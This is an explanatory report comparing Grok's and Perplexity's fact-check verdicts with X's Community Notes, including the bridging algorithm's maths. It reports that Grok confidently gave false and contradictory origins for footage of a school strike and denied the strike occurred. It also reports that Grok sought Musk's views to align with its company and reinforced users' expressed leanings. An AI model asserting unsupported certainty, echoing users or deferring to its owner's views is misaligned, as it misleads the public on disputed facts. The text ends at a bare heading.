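# AI Fact-Check Verdicts and Cross-Viewpoint Community Notes on Contested Political Facts

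## Two ways to answer a disputed political claim

Users of the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, can now check a doubtful political claim in two ways without leaving the page. They can ask Grok, an AI assistant whose public reply appears in the same conversation as soon as the model has generated it. Or they can wait for a Community Note, a short sourced comment written by other users. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

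### Facts, values and framing

A contested political fact is a claim that evidence could settle but whose truth political camps dispute. Whether unemployment rose last year is a factual question, while whether the government should have raised unemployment benefits is a question of values that fact-checking can't resolve. Americans disagree about which kind of dispute divides them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 54% attributed political division more to different beliefs about how to address major problems, and 43% more to reliance on different facts. Republicans chose beliefs by 62% to 36%, while Democrats narrowly chose facts. Although 62% of respondents said they could easily understand the difference between fact and opinion, only 37% found it easy to know whether information is true.

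In an invented example, a user posts on X the day after an election that a county counted 52,300 ballots but has only 50,100 registered voters. The ballot count is right, but the user took the number of voters from a web page that the county last updated in April. The official roll on election day held 61,000 names. Two public numbers are enough to show that the claim is false, but both come from election officials, and 32% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted government certifications of election results only a little or not at all. The evidence can settle the claim for anyone who accepts the county's records, but part of the audience may not accept them.

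In another version of the post, the user writes that the county added 10,900 names to its roll between April and November, and ends with "Draw your own conclusions." The number is correct. Whether any of the new names are fraudulent is also a factual question, but the user never asserts that they are. One reader could fairly call the post true, while another could call it misleading because people often register shortly before they vote. The records can't settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about framing, though it also involves a factual claim.

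Cases like this are common. Meta runs its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared there in the month before the November 2026 midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some debunked claims by politicians, but many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

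### What each system does with the ballot post

An AI arbiter is a single AI model, such as Grok or Perplexity, that someone asks whether a claim is true. Its answer is a verdict: true, false, mixed, or declined. Someone who doubts the ballot post replies to it with "@grok is this true?" The model usually runs a web search, then generates a short reply, perhaps that the voter figure is out of date and the claim is false. The reply appears in the thread immediately, without an editor reviewing it or anyone else having to agree with it.

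Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on a working paper in which Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to ask for a fact check between March and September 2025. Allowing for other wordings, they put the total, which includes some jokes, at almost 1.4 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants.

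In Community Notes, a human contributor who sees the ballot post writes a note such as "The voter figure dates from April; the official roll on election day listed 61,000 voters," with a link to the roll. Other contributors, known as raters, mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software then compares their ratings with the same people's ratings of earlier notes. If raters who have usually disagreed favour this one, it earns Helpful status and becomes a displayed note, visible to everyone under the post. Ranking notes by agreement among people who usually disagree, instead of by majority, is called bridging. Many helpful ratings from one camp are not enough, though the exact threshold depends on a scoring formula. The software uses only rating histories, with no labels for who is on the left or the right.

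*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and found that 19,569, or about 9%, reached Helpful status. If no note on the ballot post reaches that status, the public sees no note under it and can't easily tell whether no one wrote one, too few people rated it, or the camps disagreed about it.

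Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, defend its silence in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. They argue that a correct note has little point if it will not inform the people who read it, and that a note one side finds unfair may reduce trust in all other notes. This is persuasive for a note that is merely tactless, because someone can write a better one, but less so for a specific, well-sourced note that one side still dislikes, because withholding it also deprives the readers who would have learned from it.

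A note's wording considerably affects its chances of success. The interviewer had noticed that the most polarised notes tend to make broad assertions, such as that the 2020 election was fair, while successful notes correct a particular statistic or identify an old photograph. If that pattern holds, a note about the April figure should do better than one assuring readers that the county's elections are secure.

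The team also avoids the phrase "fact check". Its first design was an orange box headed "This is misleading information". After many revisions, the box read "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". A displayed note therefore doesn't formally rule a post true or false. This complicates any comparison with an arbiter's verdicts, because researchers have to infer from the note's existence that the post was misleading.

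### From Birdwatch to Grok

Keith Coleman, who leads the project at X, dates the idea to the end of 2019. Platforms then relied on their own safety teams or on partnerships with professional media organisations. Coleman's team saw three faults in this: checks often took days, small staffs could review only a few claims, and many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) later gave some support to the alternative. In the study, 1,128 laypeople rated the headlines and opening lines of 207 news articles, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers who had researched each article. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd matched the professionals about as well as the professionals matched one another.

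Twitter opened a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 participants on the first day. The pilot did not yet use bridging. A note needed 84% helpful ratings to count as valid, and readers had to visit a separate site to see the notes. Contributors at first wrote under their own names, on the theory that readers would want to know who stood behind a correction. As Baxter and colleagues recall, contributors disliked the idea of their names appearing on a president's tweet, so the team made the system anonymous. The team developed the bridging algorithm on ratings from the pilot, showed the resulting notes to about a fifth of US users for some months, and launched across the country in October 2022 and worldwide that December. Around the same time, Birdwatch became Community Notes.

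Meta followed in January 2025, announcing that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt notes instead. By September 2026 it counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July alone. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and doubts that the totals demonstrate success. In September Meta also began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, as a step towards ending professional fact-checking there. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking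 with Community Notes* (2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that TikTok and YouTube have also adopted features similar to Community Notes.

Grok began answering users publicly on X in early March 2025. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) notes that submissions to Community Notes fell substantially at about the same time. In another working paper that Indicator describes, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected participation from the three months before Grok's arrival. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the projection. Three months is a short base for a trend, and Renault and his co-authors decline to call the link causal, but the timing is consistent with some users treating Grok as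 a substitute for Community Notes. The two approaches have also begun to merge. Since 2 September 2025, X has let automated accounts, called AI note writers, draft notes for human raters to judge.

### The quarrel over professional fact-checkers

Both systems now do work that professional fact-checkers used to do, and the professionals struggled partly because of their reputation. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in a Pew Research Center article on partisan views of fact-checkers, report a survey in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. The figures for news organisations were higher, at 89% and 57%, so some of the suspicion was probably of journalism in general. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended Meta's US fact-checking programme, he said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", had destroyed more trust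 than they created, and had become a tool of censorship.

The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, replied within days with *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). The letter points out that Meta had required its partners to pass the network's yearly verification, which rules out party affiliation and policy advocacy. It adds that fact-checkers never had the power to remove a post or an account. Meta's staff decided whether to label a false post or reduce its reach, and Meta exempted politicians from checking although the fact-checkers wanted them included. PolitiFact, one of the US partners, made the same two points. The letter also connects Meta's decision to politics, noting that Donald Trump, then about to take office, had said it was "probably" a response to his threats against Zuckerberg.

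The fact-checkers have the stronger argument on censorship, since Meta imposed the penalties. Their answer to the charge of bias is less complete. Verification covers an organisation's affiliations and methods, but one with impeccable methods could still choose its targets unevenly.

Community Notes offers a partial test of whether platforms penalised Republicans more often because fact-checkers were biased. If so, the gap should close when users from both camps must agree on a note, but Renault and colleagues found that it did not. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70% of those whose note reached Helpful status, or 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts. An excess of Democratic contributors could explain the lopsided proposals, but requiring agreement from both camps should then have narrowed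 the difference, and it widened instead. Unequal totals are therefore poor evidence of bias. However, many critics use "bias" to mean that professional fact-checkers judge claims unfairly or choose them unevenly, and this result does not rule that out.

Many Americans still accept professional fact-checkers. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports a January 2025 poll of 1,003 adults, in which 63% of respondents and 55% of Republicans accepted independent fact-checkers as a way for platforms to verify health claims. Only 48% of respondents accepted community notes, but opposition was similar, at 16% for fact-checkers and 19% for notes. Most of the gap in acceptance came from people with no view of notes, which were new to much of the public. Opinions on health claims may not carry over to elections.

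Funding is now the more pressing difficulty. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier. Of the organisations that described their finances, 76% called themselves vulnerable or in crisis. This also matters for the newer systems, because volunteers who write notes and AI models that search the web often rely on existing reporting.

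### Four yardsticks

Both systems can decline to answer, so a useful measure of their accuracy is precision, the share of published answers that are correct. A system can raise its precision by answering only the easy cases, so precision means little without coverage, the share of doubted or false posts on which the public gets any answer. Speed matters along with coverage, because a correction to the ballot post that appears three days later misses most of the people who saw the claim. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false midterm posts in its sample, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

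Coverage figures depend heavily on which posts are counted. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a Meta spokesperson's claim that notes label twice as many posts a day as the old US fact-checking programme did. But notes appeared on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of the X posts it had checked. Both statements can be true because volunteers and professionals pick different posts.

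Perceived legitimacy means that people in opposing camps accept an answer, and the process behind it, as fair. Neither system starts from a strong position. Only 9% of AP-NORC's respondents were very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI bot had verified it, and only 11% because most people think it true, compared with 39% for a non-partisan source. Bridging depends on readers seeing agreement between opponents as non-partisan and not as one more majority. An AI arbiter has no such agreement behind its answers, so it needs another way to be seen as non-partisan.

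Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is for outsiders, such as an organised group of raters, or the platform's owner to skew the answers. X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, and Baxter and colleagues say the company has no button for promoting or demoting a single note. An AI arbiter's operator can control its answers more directly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that users do not normally see.

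## How an AI assistant reaches a verdict

Someone who asks Grok about the ballot post sees only the question and the reply. In between, software passes the post to the model, which searches for evidence and writes an answer under its developer's instructions. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict, and small differences can give the next user a different verdict.

### The request

Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the message users sent Grok most often in its first six months on X. But "this" can refer to several claims in one post. The ballot post gives a correct ballot count and an outdated voter total, and it implies that someone cast illegal votes, which doesn't follow from those figures. The verdict depends on which of these claims the model checks. In the second version of the post, the only stated claim is correct, so the model has to decide whether to address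 the insinuation as well.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied what people want from the bot. They randomly sampled Grok's public replies from 7 March 2025, when it arrived on X, to 28 May, and retrieved the posts that prompted them. This gave 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply. An AI model sorted the prompts by purpose, and two research assistants labelled 500 pairs as a check. Requests for information made up 36.6% of prompts and requests for verification 17.8%. Others wanted support in a debate (12.5%) or a joke (9.9%). The verification share is more than double the 7.6% that Renault and his co-authors found, probably because they counted only recognisable fact-checking requests in English, while Bobek and colleagues classified every prompt in any language. Requests for information and verification are also hard to separate, since a user who asks how many registered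 voters the county has may be checking the post too.

Of the users in the sample, 76.8% prompted Grok only once, and 1.46% did so five times or more. Some of this was surely early experimentation, and habits may have changed since. But someone who asks only once cannot discover that asking again, or rewording the question, might produce a different answer.

Not every request is sincere, either. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". An AI model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Where Grok answered, 89.8% of the disputes were about a stated fact, as in the ballot post, and about 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic.

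### What the model sees

The model receives more than the user's few words. *Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces a system prompt for Grok 4 that lists tools for analysing X profiles, posts and the links in them. The paper implies that a model with such tools could open the county page that the ballot post relies on. There it would find the user's figure of 50,100, which would confirm the error unless the model took account of the April date.

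The surrounding thread can also influence the reply. In July 2025 xAI, Grok's developer, blamed the bot's hateful posts on instructions including "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI found that these instructions led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already expressed in the same thread. The instructions have since changed, but any model that reads a thread may absorb its assumptions. A question posted beneath fifty angry replies about a stolen election gives the model a different starting point from the same question posted first.

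### Finding evidence

The model next has to turn the request into a search. A good query for the ballot post would look for the county's official roll on election day. Even if the roll is on a public website, the model may be unable to retrieve it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026), who studies election rumours, describes building an AI note writer for Community Notes and finding that state and local government sites frequently block automated retrieval. Officials sometimes explained an incident on Facebook or X, where a person could read the explanation but the bot often could not. The bot then had to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. On election day there may be nothing to retrieve, because the officials who know what happened are busy running the election.

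Grok has an advantage over DiResta's bot on X, because DiResta would have to pay for access to posts. But Grok still can't read a county website that blocks it. AI assistants may also be unable to read fact-checkers' own pages. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for AI services, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

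A model that can't open a source won't necessarily give a cautious answer. If the April page is open and the November roll is blocked, the model has an official figure that supports the post and nothing that contradicts it. It could call the claim true and cite the county, and the verdict would be wrong even though every document it used was genuine.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved the models' ratings only moderately, even though the fact checks were online. When the researchers instead supplied relevant PolitiFact summaries, the models' macro F1 scores rose by 233% on average. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of each category's cases that a model finds, then averages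 across the categories. The summaries came close to containing the answer, so the test reveals little about how well models weigh conflicting evidence, but it suggests that finding the right page was a bigger obstacle than understanding it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better.

Searching X adds recent material, including the rumours being checked. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* quotes a reply from Grok that describes looking for consensus among "verified agencies" while prioritising real-time data from X, including posts with high engagement. A chatbot's description of how it works is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. But if this description is roughly right, a rumour that thousands of people have repeated could come back in the search results and look like corroboration.

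### From evidence to a written answer

The model's training affects how it reads the results. DiResta notes that the same election rumours recur every cycle in new locations, so the training data probably includes many claims about counties with more ballots than voters, and their explanations. That should help with the ballot post, because an outdated roll is a likely cause. But the same expectation could mislead the model when something unusual has happened.

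Training may also discourage AI assistants from declining to give a verdict. RTÉ cites OpenAI research that found language models give false answers partly because training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's answers on 24,439 posts. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to rate only 2.1%. No one knows how many it should have declined, but 2.1% looks low for a service that people often consult about recent posts. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median verification request came about six hours after the post.

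The system prompt then sets rules for the answer. The Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* permitted the model to ignore a user's demand for a fixed format or a partisan response to a "subjective political question". This rule depends on the model classifying the question correctly. The ballot claim is political but not subjective, and a model that treats it as subjective might offer a balanced discussion when a number would settle the matter. The developer, whose page now carries the name SpaceXAI, publishes the prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot on X, so outsiders can at least examine such rules.

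Finally, the model summarises its findings in a short public reply, and readers have to work out the verdict, which can be hard. When two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren into true, false, mixed and declined, they agreed on 84%. They agreed on 99% of the replies that both considered plainly true or false, and nearly all their disagreements were over whether a reply was mixed. A reply such as "The ballot count is correct, but the voter total dates from April" is hard to classify because it sounds partly favourable even though the post's main point no longer holds.

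Few people other than the user who asked will read the assistant's reply. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample received 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. This limits the damage from a single wrong answer, but it also means that two users who receive contradictory answers may never find out.

### Why two users get different answers

Users control one cause of the verdict, which is the wording of their question. Asking "Why did this county count more ballots than it has voters?" treats the claim as true, while asking "Is this true?" leaves it open. In 2025 The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* described a similar pair of questions about the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. When asked directly about his education, Grok described a controversy over whether he holds a degree. When asked why he read from a teleprompter despite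 being educated, it affirmed that he has a BA and an MA.

Researchers have found the same weakness in controlled tests. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, report that prompt wording had shifted performance on claim verification by as much as 3–6% in earlier work, and that the problem persisted in the models they tested. Their remedy, which splits a claim into questions that assume nothing, improved results by up to 2–5%. Individual verdicts may change more than these averages show, since switches from right to wrong can offset switches from wrong to right. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), politically loaded terms moved models towards the side the terms signalled, and sometimes reversed the models' position. That experiment measured political stances, so it is only indirectly relevant to a dispute over voter numbers.

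Wording can also change what a model searches for. In July 2025, xAI found that the question "What do you think?" led Grok 4 to look up what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the topic. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model treated itself as having no opinion and tried to align with the company instead. xAI then changed the prompt.

Two users who ask the same question can get answers based on different sources. If a local newspaper publishes the election-day roll at noon, someone who asks at one o'clock should get a better answer than someone who asked at eleven. Answers also vary by assistant. *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper on fact-checking requests by Renault and co-authors, found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of the posts both had rated, one called the claim true and the other false.

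Some of the variation is random. A language model builds its reply piece by piece from a range of probable continuations, so an early difference can lead to a different conclusion. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested this by sending several models the same 70 prompts five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave inconsistent labels on 11 of the prompts and cited a different passage on 23. The prompts concerned medical documents, not politics, but repeating them exactly ruled out wording as the cause of the differences. Running a fresh search each time adds another source of variation.

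In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) found wider swings in some versions of Grok. They asked models to score the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, with randomness set to its minimum. In 20 identical runs in November 2025, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast gave scores from 25 to 70. Several Claude and Gemini models returned the same number every time, so large random variation isn't inevitable. A stable answer can still be wrong. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast scored the claim at 70 to 75 in every run, while most models from other companies gave it 40 or less.

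The same study shows why tests of a company's model may not reflect what the public gets. Programmers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which bypasses the consumer app and some of its instructions and settings. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim an average score of 75 through the API. On Grok's free web interface, 13 of 15 runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement. The gap may be a different size for Grok's reply bot on X, which is separate from the web interface. On X, Renault and his co-authors found that API versions of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

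Companies raise this difference in their own defence. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published errors it had found through APIs, OpenAI replied that the test did not represent the usual ChatGPT experience and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the underlying images or videos. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair objections to the test, but they don't help a user on X know which configuration is answering.

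### A school strike with three locations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. ASL19, a group that runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, says the strike killed 160 children and five staff. The Associated Press called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Frankel (2026) attributes it to the United States in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. At the time, many users on X doubted that the strike had happened.

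A video of the damaged building spread within hours, and people asked Grok where it came from. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) collects the replies. Grok first told users that the video showed the aftermath of the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When someone asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When another user pointed this out, Grok repeated the claim, wrote that the details "all match exactly", and denied that any US-Israeli strike on an Iranian school had happened. It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later, it correctly placed the video in Minab, claiming a "100%" match. All three answers appeared within about a day.

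A shortage of reliable reports explains only part of this. On the day of the strike, the reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a location in Minab and posted the coordinates on X. Factnameh began verifying footage in the first hours. ASL19 counted 147 Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. The count covers the whole war and doesn't establish that the replies were correct, but it shows that Grok could find specialist work while the wrong answers were circulating. Grok used this evidence for some users and not for others.

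According to RTÉ, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat found that Grok's answers also seemed to reflect posts on X that dismissed the footage as recycled propaganda. People often pass off old footage as new in wartime, so the model's guess was plausible but wrong. This was worse than an ordinary mistake about a location because it gave users who already suspected a hoax what looked like independent confirmation.

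The fault also affected photographs and more than one company's assistant. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok wrongly said a real photograph of the victims' graves was taken in Jakarta, then contradicted itself in other replies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Google's Gemini also reportedly misidentified a real photograph of the graves.

Full Fact's trial shows more systematically how models answer before and after reliable reporting appears. From February 2026, its staff asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated. When asked again, some models corrected themselves, often citing the new article, while others repeated the mistake. Grok withdrew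 a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

An AI assistant can fail often on breaking news and still do better elsewhere. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok for a single judgement on fast-moving news or images of conflict, but says Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong across many posts.

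### When the source is a Community Note

An assistant on X can also read the notes that the platform displays. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined an early case from June 2025, in which Grok replied to 312 requests about an AI-generated video presented as footage of the destroyed airport in Tel Aviv. Its answers conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at the airport. It began citing the note within about a minute of the note's earliest known sighting, and cited it 67 times when calling the video inauthentic. Grok's accuracy improved, though it still treated the footage as real in some replies.

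This could work well for the ballot post, because a note that links to the November roll may supply the one source the model's search missed. But if Grok's reply merely repeats the note, a user who sees both has only one piece of evidence, and any error in the note will reappear in the reply. The problem is worse when an AI note writer drafted the note, because its search may have missed the same sources as Grok's. For researchers, too, agreement between Grok and a displayed note is weak evidence of accuracy if Grok had already read the note.

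Users also can't count on the model to follow a note. RTÉ reports that in March 2026, Grok wrongly identified a real video of fires in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users attached a note to its reply, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, publicly told the bot to revise its answer based on the note. Grok replied that it had rechecked the sources and again named the California fire.

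## How the bridging algorithm decides which notes are shown

X decides whether to show a Community Note with a statistical model of how people rate notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) built the first version at Twitter and described it in *Birdwatch*. They adapted matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films that estimates a viewer's tastes from past ratings. Community Notes uses nearly the same arithmetic to estimate how much of a note's support comes from raters who share its viewpoint, so that X can judge the note on its remaining support.

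### The formula

The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note score + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The overall average is the same for every rating. Generosity is positive for a rater who marks most notes helpful and negative for a harsh one, so approval from someone who is easily pleased raises a note's score less. The note score, which X's code calls the note intercept, is the support that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains, and whether a note is shown depends mainly on it. The last term accounts for agreement between people who think alike. It multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if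 they differ. If either factor is near zero, the term has little effect.

The software adjusts all the values in small steps to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings. This method, called least squares, would work badly on its own because most people rate very few notes. In the data that Wojcik and colleagues used, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. With so little information, the software could match the ratings almost perfectly with absurd values.

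Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty that grows as a value moves away from zero. A value then moves away from zero only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty is the square of the value multiplied by a constant, which is 0.15 for the overall average, generosity and the note score, but only 0.03 for viewpoint factors. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they considered it worse to show a poor note than to miss a good one.

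The constants have stayed the same even though the data has grown greatly. Wojcik and colleagues fitted their first model to about 7,000 notes and 3,300 raters. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the current model is fitted to roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits it every hour.

### Where the viewpoints come from

The software learns the viewpoint factors from rating histories, not from declared party or the text of the notes. It reduces its prediction error by giving similar factors to people who have rated the same notes in the same way, and factors of opposite sign to people who have usually disagreed. The same process gives each note its factor. Which side is positive is arbitrary. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that reversing every sign would leave all the predictions unchanged.

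In the United States, the resulting scale roughly matches the left-right political divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the model to 133 million ratings and compared it with information not used in the model. They found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. The rated political bias of a news outlet also had a correlation of 0.74 with the factor of the contributor citing it.

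A new rater has no history, so the penalty keeps their factor close to zero until they have submitted enough ratings. Goyal and colleagues observe that this makes the newcomer look like a neutral rater, whose approval raises a note's score most. The default is reasonable for honest newcomers, but manipulators can exploit it.

### Two notes on the ballot post

Suppose the ballot post attracts two notes. One is sweeping: "This county's elections are secure and this is a lie." The other is the specific note about the outdated April figure. The same 40 people rate both. Thirty have a viewpoint factor of −0.5 and ten have +0.5. The overall average is 0.2 and every rater has a generosity of zero. (The fitted average can be well below the plain average of all ratings, because the penalty applies to it too.)

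All 30 raters on the negative side rate the sweeping note helpful, and all 10 on the positive side rate it not helpful. Half of each group rate the specific note helpful, and the other half rate it somewhat helpful. Both notes average 0.75, so a system that only averaged the ratings would score them equally.

Each note can be pictured as a straight line on a graph, with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and the note score is the line's height at the neutral midpoint minus the overall average. The sweeping note's line falls from 1 on one side to 0 on the other and passes the midpoint at 0.5, so its score is 0.30. The specific note's line is flat at 0.75, so its score is 0.55. Having more raters on the negative side raises the sweeping note's average but not its line's height at the midpoint.

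The penalties reduce both scores. With the raters' own values held fixed, the results are as follows.

| Note | 30 raters at −0.5 | 10 raters at +0.5 | Average rating | Note score | Note's viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | all helpful | all not helpful | 0.75 | 0.27 | −0.87 |
| Specific | half helpful, half somewhat helpful | half helpful, half somewhat helpful | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.10 |

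The ten opponents made the sweeping note easy to recognise as divisive. If all 40 raters had instead come from the −0.5 group and marked the note helpful, the ratings would fit a good note and a partisan one equally well. Because the algorithm penalises viewpoint less than the note score, it would attribute more than half of the support to viewpoint and give the note a score of 0.32. More ratings from the same group could never raise the score above 0.36. With equal penalties, it would climb towards 0.64, well above the level that X requires for display.

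### From note score to display

The main model shows a note only if its note score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint factor is strictly between -0.5 and 0.5. The specific note meets both conditions, and the sweeping note meets neither.

The limit on the viewpoint factor matters most when a note's supporters lean only slightly to one side. If forty raters with a viewpoint factor of −0.2 all rated a note helpful, it would score 0.56, because the model can't attribute such strong support to such mild views. But the note's own viewpoint factor would be −0.56, which is outside the limit, so the note would not be shown.

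*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further checks in the current software. A note's helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin, and the reasons raters select can also block it. X also leaves out ratings from people it considers unreliable. In the 2022 version, the software fitted the model once to give every note a provisional label, then kept only raters whose early ratings had matched those labels at least 66% of the time. It also excluded people who had written too many poor notes. It then fitted the model again without the excluded raters, who made up about half the total.

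This filter removes careless raters, but it is partly circular, because it measures reliability by agreement with the system's own results. A rater who is often right when most others are wrong could fail it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that judging raters by consensus pressures minorities to rate with the majority.

In the original design, a note with a score of −0.08 or less received the status "not helpful", and one between −0.08 and 0.40 received "needs more ratings". *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 88.1% had the status "needs more ratings", 7.9% "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful". The "needs more ratings" label is misleading for a note like the sweeping one, which lacks support from the other side. If a thousand people rated it in the same pattern, its score would settle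 near 0.30 and it would keep the same status.

### Did bridging choose better notes?

Before Twitter showed notes to the public, Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the formula improved on the pilot's original rule of 84% helpful ratings. They surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, others saw it with a note, and all said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A separate group judged whether the note was helpful.

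In the December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes selected by the bridging formula were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen under the 84% rule. Members of both parties also found the bridging notes more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, Democrats by about three percentage points and Republicans by about ten.

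Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. The April 2022 survey, with 15,935 respondents and new notes, is a fairer test. In that survey, the notes reduced agreement with the misleading claims by 26%, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. However, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans, so agreement among contributors didn't produce equal approval among readers.

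The survey also asked whether the tweet was accurate, and the notes had no significant effect on the answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still called the tweet accurate because they felt it expressed a larger truth. For example, someone who learns that the county's voter figure was out of date might still believe that the post was right about elections in general. In another experiment, conducted during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The company that owned the system ran all these tests, but the comparison between selection rules is still useful because both rules drew on the same contributors.

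### Why a well-liked note can stay hidden

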